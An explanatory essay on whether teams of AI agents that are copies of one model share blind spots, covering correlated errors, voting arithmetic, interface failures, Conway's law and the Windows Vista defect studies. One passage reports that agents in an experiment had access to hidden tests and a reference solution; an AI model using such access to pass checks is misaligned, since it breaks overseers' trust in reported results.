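# Do multi-agent systems built from copies of one model share the model's blind spots?

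## Copies, blind spots and two ways a team of agents can fail

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one job. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read files, write code and act on the results. These systems are often used for software, because a large program can be too big for one agent to keep in view. Often every agent in the group runs on the same model. For example, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an optional, experimental team mode in which a lead session starts several "teammates". Each runs on the lead's model unless the user has chosen another, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Agents that run on the same model are *copies*, or instances, of it. They have the same weights, the numbers that training sets, but each has its own *context*, the text it can see at a given moment. The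 worry is that copies also have the same *blind spots*, kinds of error that a model repeatedly makes or overlooks.

Suppose two copies each write half of a payment program. Both halves need a calendar, and both treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. That rule fails for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The halves agree with each other, but the program schedules a payment for 29 February 2100, which is not a real date.

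Now suppose the dates are right, but one half passes on the price of a $10.99 order as 1099, in cents, and the other half expects dollars. The customer gets a bill for $1,099. Real payment services also use cents. Under the rules in Stripe's *Supported currencies*, a program enters 1099 to charge 10.99 US dollars.

The leap-year fault is an example of a *correlated error*. Errors are correlated when several agents make them on the same inputs more often than their separate error rates would predict. A single shared mistake could be coincidence, so it takes many cases to show a correlation. The mix-up of units is an *interface failure*. An *interface* is what one part of a program may assume about another, such as names, data types, units and the order of calls. An interface failure appears only when someone combines parts that each pass their own tests. Checking either half against a correct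 calendar exposes the leap-year fault, but testing one half alone won't expose the mix-up of units.

### What copies share, and what they do not

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text and then drawing one at random. Copies share the weights that determine these probabilities, so they have the same knowledge, misconceptions and habits of style. They differ in their random draws and their contexts. One copy has read the price list while another has read the billing code, and each has its own assigned role, which is also text in its context.

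Two copies answering the same question are therefore like two throws of one loaded die. The throws are independent, but both are biased the same way. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, a second attempt will probably avoid a chance error made in the first. But when the model gets a question wrong nine times in ten, a second attempt will probably repeat the error, and a vote among many attempts will confirm it.

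Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated these cases by experiment. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. The questions were school science and trivia and the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about code written in 2026. The difference between the trends still matters, because a better model may make fewer inconsistent errors without losing its blind spots.

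Newer models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which also affects how often they repeat errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the Qwen3 model at two sizes with its reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem coincided more often in all ten comparisons; on one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. But reasoning also made the model wrong less often, and the share of problems on which it failed more than half the time shrank by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting did not become much worse overall.

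### The arithmetic of missing a fault together

Take two checkers that each miss a fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². Let r be the correlation between the misses, which is their covariance, P(both miss) − p², divided by the variance of a single miss, p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If each checker misses 10% of faults (p = 0.1), the share that both miss is 1% at r = 0, 5.5% at r = 0.5 and 10% at r = 1. At r = 1, the second checker catches no faults that the first one misses.

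A hypothetical example shows how blind spots produce such a correlation. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 5.3% of faults and has an independent 5% chance of missing each of the others. One copy then misses 10% of all faults, and two copies together miss 5.5%, the same as at r = 0.5. A third copy lowers the figure to about 5.3%, where it stays no matter how many more are added. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calls this kind of remainder a shared-failure floor.

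For groups that vote, researchers often convert the correlation into an *effective number of independent votes*. With n votes and the same correlation r between every pair, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five votes at r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no panel is worth more than two independent votes. The five models in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) came close to this example, with a correlation of about 0.52 and an effective count of 1.6.

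The formula comes from survey statistics. If one vote has variance v, the average of n votes with correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this expression to show why the variance never falls to zero while r stays positive. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m, so setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

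The effective number shows that a panel of copies is worth fewer independent checkers than its size suggests, but it is a poor estimate of how often the majority will be wrong. In the invented case above, a majority of five copies misses 5.4% of faults, compared with 0.9% for five independent checkers. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models correlated votes on trading decisions with a beta distribution. If the difficulty of faults varies smoothly, following the same kind of distribution, the majority misses 8.4%, even though p = 0.1, r = 0.5 and the effective number of 1.7 are unchanged.

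### Repeating a task and dividing it

This arithmetic assumes *redundancy*, which means giving several agents the same task, then comparing their results or letting them vote. *Decomposition* splits a task into different parts and gives each part to a different agent. Anchan and Sen model the two separately because they have different drawbacks. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the agents' failures differ. Decomposition gives each agent a short, fresh context, but some information is lost whenever one agent hands work to another.

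They tested decomposition on a bookkeeping task, using copies of one model. They calculated from runs of single agents and single handoffs that passing the work to a fresh copy every five steps should start to beat using a single agent when the task is ten steps long. The divided version did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they ran nothing shorter than 20, so the crossover at ten remains a prediction. The copies did better because each had less text to keep track of, and correlated errors played no part in the result.

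In practice, agent teams mostly divide a task into parts. Anthropic lists building new features among the best uses of its agent teams because each teammate can own a separate piece. In its survey of design patterns, *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found voting in only three cases, or 2.8%. Most measurements of correlated errors come from teams whose agents all do the same task, because researchers can compare errors only when several agents have faced the same question. Those measurements don't carry over directly to teams that divide the work, and for one purpose correlated errors even have the opposite effect.

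Suppose a program has two parts, each faulty in 10% of projects, and works only if both parts are sound. If the faults are independent, the program works in 81% of projects. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it works in 85.5%, because the faults tend to occur in the same projects. Correlation therefore makes a two-part program slightly more likely to work, even though it makes a pair of checkers less reliable. Using a measured correlation in this calculation would be rash, since the copies are doing different tasks, not answering the same question. But correlated errors alone are not a reason to avoid dividing work among copies.

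A team can also do badly because its members' work doesn't fit together, even when each part is sound, and this has nothing to do with blind spots. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five copies of one model sets of twenty small programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median run had 4 failed tests along the way. When the agents divided the work among themselves, the median was 19. They overwrote each other's files and started on functions before the code underneath existed. Both arrangements used the same three models, so shared weights cannot explain the gap. Organization also affects what human teams build. According to Conway's law, a system's design mirrors the communication structure of the organization that made it.

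### The puzzle of the unstated convention

Copies should have an advantage at the boundary between parts, because a specification never covers everything. If it leaves open whether a price is in cents or dollars, the agents writing the two parts both have to guess, and copies tend to guess alike.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this tendency is in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models, 50 times each, to name a city, a color, a letter and nine other things. In one condition, any valid answer was acceptable. In another, the model would earn a reward only if its answer matched that of a second, unseen model, and in a third, only if the answers differed. They also asked 301 people the same questions. The table shows how often two answers matched.

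| Pair | Any answer will do | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies match far better than people do, and better than different models. They are worse at differing, an ability one would want in a second reviewer. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the random draws are, lowered agreement in all three conditions, so the copies became better at differing but worse at matching.

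The 58% is probably the more relevant figure for a programming team, since an agent that writes down a price without noticing that it could have used another unit is not trying to match anyone. Conventions in code are likely to have stronger defaults than the choice of a city, but copies need very high agreement on each convention to agree on all of them. If a program rests on twenty unstated conventions and two copies agree on each with a probability of 95%, independently, they agree on all twenty only 36% of the time.

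Copies that share a habit can also make different choices when their contexts differ. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that groups drawn from one model family are better at coordinating without communication, because their answers vary less. But after long reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often defaulted to the first option in a shuffled list. Two copies that do this will choose differently if their lists start with different options. The payment program could go wrong in the same way if each copy uses the unit it has just read, and one has read a shop's price list in dollars while the other has read Stripe's instructions in cents.

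Two copies of a model can make the same guess about an interface and still be wrong about the rest of the software. Agents on recent models still make such guesses. *GameSWE* (2026), a test in which agents modify existing video games, reports that they write plausible code for interfaces they assume instead of the ones the game provides. In one task for the card game Balatro, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote code that would add three new cards only if a certain component of the game's mod loader was a function. The loader defines that component as a table that a program can call like a function, so the code ran but none of the cards appeared. If another copy of the model had written the loader, it might well have supplied a function, and the two pieces would have worked together.

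If both copies guess that amounts in the payment program are in dollars, their halves fit together and the bill for $1,099 never appears. But Stripe reads the amount in cents, so when the program sends 100 for a $100 order, Stripe charges one dollar. Running the halves together and checking the total would have exposed a mismatch between cents and dollars, but it doesn't expose a wrong guess that both copies share. Any test whose expected amount was written by a third copy with the same habit will also miss the error.

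## Conway's law and the structure of software built by human teams

Human programmers who build two parts of one program can't assume they will make the same guesses, so they have to agree on how the parts will fit together. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, gave this need to agree as the reason designs mirror the communication within the organizations that make them. He meant systems of any kind, from compilers to public transport networks. According to Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The law implies that whoever divides a job among teams or agents also decides where the parts of the program will meet. It therefore matters for interface failures, though it has no direct bearing on shared blind spots.

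### From a division of labor to a design

In Conway's account, designers first settle the limits of the project and form a rough idea of the system's parts. They then assign each part to a group, the groups coordinate, and finally someone combines their work into a single design.

A graph of the finished system has a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that interact. A graph of the organization has a dot for each group and a line between any two groups that communicate about the design. Every part had a designer, so every dot in the system's graph has a matching group. The designers of parts that interact must have negotiated an interface, and the designers of parts that don't interact had nothing to negotiate, so the lines match too.

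Suppose a web shop has three modules, catalog, billing and shipping, each built by a separate team. Billing gets prices from the catalog, and shipping gets the list of paid orders from billing. The catalog and shipping never interact. The graphs of the system and the teams are both chains with billing in the middle, since the billing team has worked with both other teams, while the catalog and shipping teams may never have met. If one team builds both the catalog and billing, the organization's graph shrinks to two dots joined by a line, because the interface between those modules is now inside a team. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves connections in this way a *homomorphism*. Several modules may map to one team, but modules that interact always belong either to the same team or to teams that communicate.

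If the catalog and shipping teams have no way to communicate, they can't agree on an interface, so they can't build any design that needs one. Suppose customers would like to see the delivery cost beside each product. The catalog software would need to get the cost from the shipping software, so the teams will probably drop the idea or pass the request through billing. Whoever set up the three teams ruled out the direct solution, perhaps before anyone had thought of it. This is why Conway held that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". Large groups have more trouble because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the headcount. Eight people form 28 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so managers have to limit who talks to whom so that people can get work done.

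Conway's evidence was a handful of anecdotes. In one, a research organization assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler, and the COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. He put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. For example, a programmer who follows Stripe's published rule about cents has settled an interface without talking to anyone at Stripe. Reading the rule could count as communication, but the more broadly communication is defined, the fewer designs the law rules out.

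### Measuring whether products mirror organizations

Management researchers call this idea the *mirroring hypothesis*: the ties between people in a project, such as communication or a common employer, correspond to the technical dependencies in their work. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested a broad version by comparing programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organization. A commercial team is typically small, works full-time in one place and answers to a manager. A large open-source project depends on volunteers in many organizations and countries, most of whom never meet. If products mirror organizations, the open-source programs should be more *modular*, meaning that a change to one part has less effect on the rest.

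The researchers matched programs by function and, as far as they could, by size. They considered only open-source projects with many users and at least 300 source files. Firms rarely release their code, so for some of the commercial programs the researchers used the first public release of software that began inside a firm. Berkeley DB, a database, always had an open-source license, but they classed it as the product of a tight organization because a handful of developers wrote it together.

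To compare designs, they used software that finds every call from one source file to a function in another. They entered the calls in a *dependency matrix*, which has one row and one column per file and a 1 wherever the row's file calls the column's file. For the web shop, with one file per module, the matrix has two 1s, since billing calls the catalog and shipping calls billing. Multiplying the matrix by itself reveals dependencies two steps long. Here there is one: shipping depends on the catalog by way of billing. Higher powers reveal longer chains. Adding all these matrices together, counting each file as dependent on itself and writing every positive entry as 1, gives the *visibility matrix*:

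| Depends on → | Catalog | Billing | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Billing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shipping | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *propagation cost* is the share of cells that contain a 1, here six out of nine, or 67%. On average, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect that share of the system. If the catalog also called shipping to show delivery costs, that one call would complete a circle, making every module depend on every other and raising the propagation cost to 100%.

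| Product | Open-source community | Firm or small team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, closer in size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU (Apple), 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

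The open-source program has the lower propagation cost in every pair, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. If the kind of organization made no difference, the chance of this result in all five product types would be 1 in 32. The density of direct calls doesn't explain the gap, since Gnumeric has a higher density than StarCalc but less than half the propagation cost.

Gnumeric still scores far worse than the other open-source programs, perhaps because a few people did most of the work, as in a firm. One developer made almost 40% of the changes and four made about 70%, whereas the top four in the Apache web server project made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues looked for this explanation only after seeing Gnumeric's score, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

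The comparison is also less specific than Conway's claim. The researchers measured code structure but not who talked to whom, and firms differ from volunteer communities in goals, authority and location as well as in communication. They matched programs by size and type but did not test whether each pair did exactly the same things.

### Where mirroring fails

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies from many industries. Of these, 68 examined whether organizational ties matched technical dependencies. The table shows how many studies had each result.

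| Setting | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries over time | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside one firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Among firms and industries, 70% of the studies found a clear match and 8% found none. In open collaborative projects, most of which produce software, 56% of the studies found none. These studies and the matched pairs, in which open-source code fitted the hypothesis every time, tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A loose community can write modular code without giving each module its own team. Four of the five matches in open projects are findings that the code is modular or easy to understand, as one would expect from a scattered community. Most of the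 studies that found no match looked inside a project and found core developers working on many modules, or short-lived groups working closely together.

Colfer and Baldwin attribute the exceptions partly to digital tools. When a program is easy to read and change, developers can inspect its current state, alter it and see what happens, so they need to talk less. Coordination through traces left in shared work is called *stigmergy*, a term also used for social insects. It works only when each person can choose well without knowing what the others are about to do.

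Firms can depart from the pattern deliberately. When outside developers rejected the Mozilla browser's code as too complex, a team at Netscape redesigned it to be more modular while keeping its functions. This case contradicts the strict wording of Conway's law, since a tight-knit team produced a modular design. Dividing work into modules can fail if nobody yet understands how the parts depend on each other. Chrysler gave a supplier a written interface for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers, but the supplier misunderstood some of the specifications and the design failed. The second attempt succeeded after engineers at the two companies began to meet in person and telephone daily.

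Grewe (2025), in *A Quantitative Study on Conway’s Law in Technical Architectures*, found by regression that more modular networks of programmers are associated with more modular software. The study links two programmers if they recently changed the same code. This measure is convenient, but it comes from the code's own history. Programmers who work on cleanly separated modules will rarely edit the same code, so their network can look modular even if they talk often. Researchers at Microsoft have also used the organization chart of Windows Vista to predict defects, which are a different outcome from the structure of the code.

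### Does the organization shape the design, or the design the organization?

When a system's modules match the teams that built it, either could have shaped the other. Colfer and Baldwin trace the view that technology shapes the organization to the organization theorist James Thompson, who argued in 1967 that managers should group people whose tasks depend on each other. Conway's account allows for both directions, since designers need a rough idea of the system before they can set up teams, and the teams then constrain the rest of the design.

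All seven industry studies in the table fit Thompson's direction. In each, a more modular technology arrived and the industry then broke up into specialized firms, as computing did after the modular System/360. Gnumeric may be a smaller example. Its yearly number of contributors fell from more than 50 to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues suggest that its tightly connected code put off newcomers, who had to understand so much of it before they could safely change anything.

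They also offer two explanations for the matched pairs. Programmers who sit together may gradually add connections between their modules because it is easy to ask a colleague how something works. Or the founders of open-source projects may choose modular designs because volunteers need pieces small enough to understand. Volunteers could strengthen the pattern by joining only projects that are already modular. All of these could happen at once, and researchers can't separate them by observing finished products. They could with an experiment, and although few companies would build the same product twenty times with different teams, doing so with AI agents is affordable.

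### Which premises hold for copies

Conway's argument relies on limited communication, a condition that copies of a model meet because one copy can learn what another has read only through a message or a file. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged this communication in 1,902 runs of one to sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on small programming tasks. On one task, each agent held part of a single specification, and in teams of eight, the average agent exchanged repeated messages with 5.5 of its seven teammates. On another, each agent was responsible for consecutive steps in a processing chain, and the average for teams of eight was 3.0 teammates. With sixteen agents on a sixteen-step chain, the average fell to 0.3 because the agents mostly addressed the whole team at once or relied on files.

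The agents could message anyone, so in this experiment the task shaped the communication, as Thompson would have expected. The official hierarchy had little influence. When the researchers told one agent that it was the coordinator, messages did not concentrate on it. An organization chart written into the agents' prompts therefore does not reliably show who talks to whom.

Boundaries between agents still mattered, even though the agents were copies of one model. One task was a chain of eight steps for preparing invoices. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed all ten. Every failure concerned whether to round amounts at each step or once at the end. The specification settled this, but it split the answer between the instructions for computing tax and those for formatting invoices. One agent handled both steps in the smaller teams,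 whereas in teams of eight the steps belonged to different agents, who discussed rounding in every run and never agreed. The agents also had access to the hidden tests and a reference solution, which makes the success rates hard to trust but can't explain ten failures.

Conway also assumed that parts won't fit together unless their designers have agreed, which is a less secure assumption for copies of one model. As Colfer and Baldwin restate his reasoning, components don't generally work together by pure chance. But copies tend to make similar guesses, so two agents that never communicated could build parts that connect. The program would then have a link that is missing from the communication graph. Nobody would have written down the convention the parts rely on, so a later change to one of them could easily break the connection.

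Other obstacles between human teams may largely disappear when the teams are copies of one model. A billing specialist may not understand shipping software, but a copy assigned to billing has the same training as one assigned to shipping, and can read the other's files to fill gaps in its context. Companies that cooperate have to worry about partners stealing or hoarding knowledge, whereas copies have no separate employers or careers to protect. Instructions to "own" a module might still produce some of the same behavior. Agent teams are also easy to rearrange, since a user can regroup them by rewriting a prompt. Conway wanted organizations to stay flexible because the first design is almost never the best one.

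The mirroring hypothesis doesn't clearly predict how modular an agent team's code will be. The agents have one goal and one person in charge, like a team inside a firm. But they often coordinate through shared files, like the open-source projects in which mirroring most often failed.

### Adding agents to Conway's graphs

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose extending Conway's law to organizations in which people delegate work to agents. Conway compared a graph of the organization with a graph of the system. Wang and Liu use four graphs: communication between people, delegation to agents, dependence on shared context, and software dependencies, including those between parts that tend to change together. For example, two developers might never speak while their agents read the same file of project rules. The context graph would link these developers even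 though the communication graph would not.

Wang and Liu's *augmented Conway hypothesis*, which they have not tested, is that delegation and context help explain the structure of software even after accounting for communication between people. To test it, researchers would map all four graphs onto the same tasks or modules. They would then check whether parts that depend on each other have a matching path for coordination, and whether missing paths go with more rework, merge conflicts or defects. One difficulty is that people usually delegate along the module boundaries they already have in mind, so the delegation graph will resemble the software even if it had no influence on it. *The Specification Gap* (2026), an experiment on written interfaces, takes the simpler approach of treating the agents' shared specification as their communication.

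A direct test would keep the model and task the same, let the agents choose the modules, randomly assign which agents may communicate, and compare the propagation costs of the finished programs. No published experiment appears to have done this. Destefanis and Aste varied the use of shared files, but they fixed beforehand how the work was divided into steps or fragments, and they measured messages, costs and test results. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025) compares ways of organizing agent teams on cost, productivity and quality.

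In the closest experiment, *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) tested 12 ways of organizing models to design software, in 520 runs, and had three other models score the resulting documents. In some arrangements, agents wrote three designs independently and another agent merged them. On a five-point scale, the merged designs scored between 0.10 and 0.23 lower for module structure than those of a single agent that revised its own work. The experiment can't separate two possible causes: the agents didn't communicate while designing, and the merging agent had to compress about 25,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, into roughly 5,000. The experiment also produced no code, so there were no dependencies to compare with the pattern of communication.

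## Windows Vista: organizational structure as a predictor of defects

Conway's law is about a program's structure, and a program can copy the structure of its makers' organization and still work well. Microsoft had the data to study whether the organization also affects how often the program fails: an organization chart, a log of every change to its code, and a record of failures after release.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) combined these records for the operating system Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code written by several thousand engineers. They studied its 3,404 *binaries*, which are files of machine code, such as programs and libraries, compiled from source files. For each binary, they computed eight measures of the people and departments that worked on it, then tested whether these measures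 alone could predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release.

### Eight measures of one binary

Nagappan and colleagues explain the measures with an invented company of 100 people. Three managers, AB, AC and AD, report to its head and run departments of 30, 40 and 30 people. During development, 32 engineers made 250 edits to the source files of one binary, A.dll. AB's department made 200 of these edits, AC's 40 and AD's 10.

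Several of the measures depend on who owns the binary. The owner is the lowest person in the chart whose engineers made more than 75% of the edits. The owner of A.dll is ABCA, who works two levels below AB and whose engineers made 190 edits, or 76%.

| Measure | A.dll | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the binary and still work at the company | 32 | low |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 | low |
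| Number of edits | 250 | low |
| Owner's level in the chart, counting AB, AC and AD as level 0 | 2 | high (deep in the chart) |
| Size of the owner's group as a share of the department | 7 of 30 (23%) | low |
| Share of edits from the owner's department | 200 of 250 (80%) | high |
| Share of the binary's engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 (16%) | high |
| Departments that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | low |

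The two head counts reflect familiar worries. Thirty-two engineers form 496 pairs who might misunderstand each other, and when an engineer leaves, the team loses their knowledge of the reasons behind old design decisions and bug fixes. Most of the other measures concern whether anyone is clearly in charge. A manager close to the code can judge whether a risky fix is safe. If edits come from all over the company, the only person above all the contributors may be an executive who has never worked on the binary.

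No single measure describes A.dll well. It has many contributors, which looks bad, but ABCA's five engineers averaged 38 edits each, while the other 27 contributors averaged about two. A few edits can also change the measures sharply. If three of ABCA's 190 edits had come from another group, its share would have fallen to 74.8% and ownership would have passed to someone higher in the chart.

### How well the measures predicted failures

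The researchers called a binary failure-prone if its number of failures reached a statistical threshold. They used *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum of the measures into a probability:

P(failure-prone) = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = c + a₁x₁ + … + a₈x₈.

Here x₁ to x₈ are the eight measures, and c and a₁ to a₈ are the constant and weights that best fit the data in the regression. Nagappan and colleagues fitted the weights on a random two-thirds of the binaries (2,268) and applied the fitted model to the remaining 1,136. They flagged a binary if its probability exceeded 0.5. They repeated the procedure with 50 random splits to make sure that the result didn't depend on a lucky one.

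*Precision* is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone. *Recall* is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. The researchers compared the organizational model with five others, each built from a more traditional kind of data.

| Data behind the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
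| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 100 failure-prone binaries, the organizational model found 84 and raised about 13 false alarms. The churn model found 80 and raised about 22. The test coverage model raised fewer, about 11, but only because it flagged so few binaries, and it missed 46 of the 100.

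### What lies behind the prediction

The comparison between organization and code is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The number of edits is one of the eight organizational measures and also one of the three measures in the churn model. Edits and the two head counts can be measured without an organization chart. The other five measures require one, but Nagappan and colleagues give no separate result for them. A procedure that discards unhelpful predictors kept all eight, so the chart added something, though perhaps not much.

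Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015), in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, repeated the study on 1.5 million lines of a large database product and found that the measures overlapped heavily, with a correlation of 0.84 between the number of engineers and the number of edits. They could test only seven of the measures because nobody had left the project. Their final model used the numbers of engineers and edits, plus two measures from the organizational chart: the relative size of the owner's group and the share of contributors who reported to the owner.

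The organizational model again beat churn, with a precision of 66.2% and a recall of 73.1%, against 62.9% and 61.6% for churn. But it did worse than a model that used only bugs found before release, which had a precision of 70.8% and a recall of 99.0% according to the paper's table, although the text swaps the two figures. Caglayan and colleagues predicted defects in 4,855 individual functions, which are much smaller than binaries, and they think this is the most likely reason for the different ranking. So the organizational measures have some value outside Microsoft, but the Vista study's finding that they predict defects best doesn't hold for every product.

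*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) found that measures of ownership were related to failures in both Vista and Windows 7. These measures included the number of contributors with little expertise in a component and the share of the work done by its main contributor.

These findings don't establish that organization causes failures. A difficult binary may need more engineers, more edits and help from more departments, and its difficulty may also make it fail more often. If so, reorganizing the engineers would not improve its quality. Nagappan and colleagues also counted failures without sorting them by cause. An error inside one engineer's function and a mix-up of units between two teams each count as one failure, so the study can't show how many of Vista's failures were interface failures.

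### Distance on the map and distance in the chart

Vista's engineers worked in 59 buildings in Asia, Europe and North America. One would expect this to cause problems, since people on different continents rarely meet and share few working hours. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) tested this on the same six months of Vista failures. They assigned each binary to the smallest area that accounted for at least 75% of its saved changes. For 68% of the binaries this was a single building, and for 5.9% no single continent reached 75%.

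Binaries from distributed teams had 9.2% more failures than those from teams in one place. Distributed teams tended to be larger, and adjusting for the number of developers reduced the difference to 4.6%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The next table breaks the result down by distance, with single-building binaries as the baseline. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

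| Where the developers worked | Difference in failures | After accounting for team size |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring buildings with a shared cafeteria | +15.1%* | +2.6% |
| Elsewhere on the same campus | +16.3%* | +3.9%* |
| Different campuses in one region | +12.6%* | +6.3%* |
| Different regions of one continent | +2.6% | +8.3% |
| Different continents | −5.1%* | −3.9% |

Failures don't rise steadily with distance. The 8.3% in the fourth row comes from about seven binaries, so it means little, and binaries from several continents had slightly fewer failures than those from one building. Adjusting for team size could hide some of the harm if spreading work around the world is what makes teams larger, but even the unadjusted differences are modest. Team size mattered more than distance. Adding it to the regressions raised the share of variation in failures they explained from 2–4% to 33%.

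The researchers checked whether managers had given the distributed teams easier work. They compared the size, complexity, dependencies and other properties of the two groups of binaries and found hardly any difference.

The findings of the two Vista studies are compatible because geographic distance and organizational distance were different at Microsoft. Engineers at the Indian site did not all report to a single top executive there, and engineers at different sites often had the same direct manager. People on different continents could therefore belong to the same small group, and people in one building could belong to different departments. Bird and colleagues conclude that a project whose engineers are organizationally close but geographically spread out would do better than the reverse. This is plausible, but neither study reports a regression that includes both kinds of distance. Their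 numbers also aren't directly comparable, because one study measured how accurately a model classifies binaries and the other measured a percentage change in failures.

Microsoft also worked hard to reduce the effect of distance. Every site used the same tools and combined its code with everyone else's in small steps. Experienced engineers moved from Redmond to India early in the project, and the sites took turns staying late for conference calls. On average, one engineer made 49% of the changes to a binary. Any of these practices could explain why distance had little effect, and the study can't separate their effects. The result might not hold for a company that outsources part of its work.

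### Working out who needs to talk

The Vista measures count people and locate them in the organization chart, but they don't show whether the people who needed to coordinate did so. Two engineers in different departments may have no reason to talk, or they may be changing code that has to fit together. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, distinguish these cases using a measure they had developed earlier with colleagues. It compares the coordination the work requires with the coordination that took place.

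The calculation starts with two matrices. The assignment matrix A has a row for each person and a column for each part of the program, with a 1 where the person works on the part. The dependency matrix D has a row and a column for each part, with a 1 where two parts depend on each other. The *coordination requirements* are then

CR = A × D × Aᵀ,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. This version with zeros and ones follows *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*. Cataldo and Herbsleb put counts in D instead, namely how often developers had changed two files together in the past, because in their earlier work this predicted the need to coordinate better than calls between files did.

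Take the web shop again, with its catalog, billing and shipping modules. Ana works on the catalog and Ben on billing. Chloe works on shipping and also helps with billing. Billing has a dependency with each of the other two modules, which have none with each other. Each module also counts as depending on itself, since two people who edit the same module need to coordinate. The first multiplication, A × D, connects each person to the modules that their work could affect or be affected by:

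| A × D | Catalog | Billing | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying by Aᵀ replaces the modules with the people who work on them:

| CR | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | – | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | – |

The dashes replace the entries that link people to themselves. Ben and Chloe have a 2 because they are connected in two ways: both edit billing, and Chloe's shipping module depends on Ben's billing module. Ana and Chloe share no module and might not realize they need to talk. But Chloe edits billing, which relies on Ana's catalog. If Chloe assumes catalog prices are in dollars and Ana has stored them in cents, customers will get the wrong bill.

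Now suppose that Ana talks to Ben and Ben talks to Chloe, but Ana and Chloe never talk. *Socio-technical congruence* is the share of required links that exist in practice, here two out of three, or 67%.

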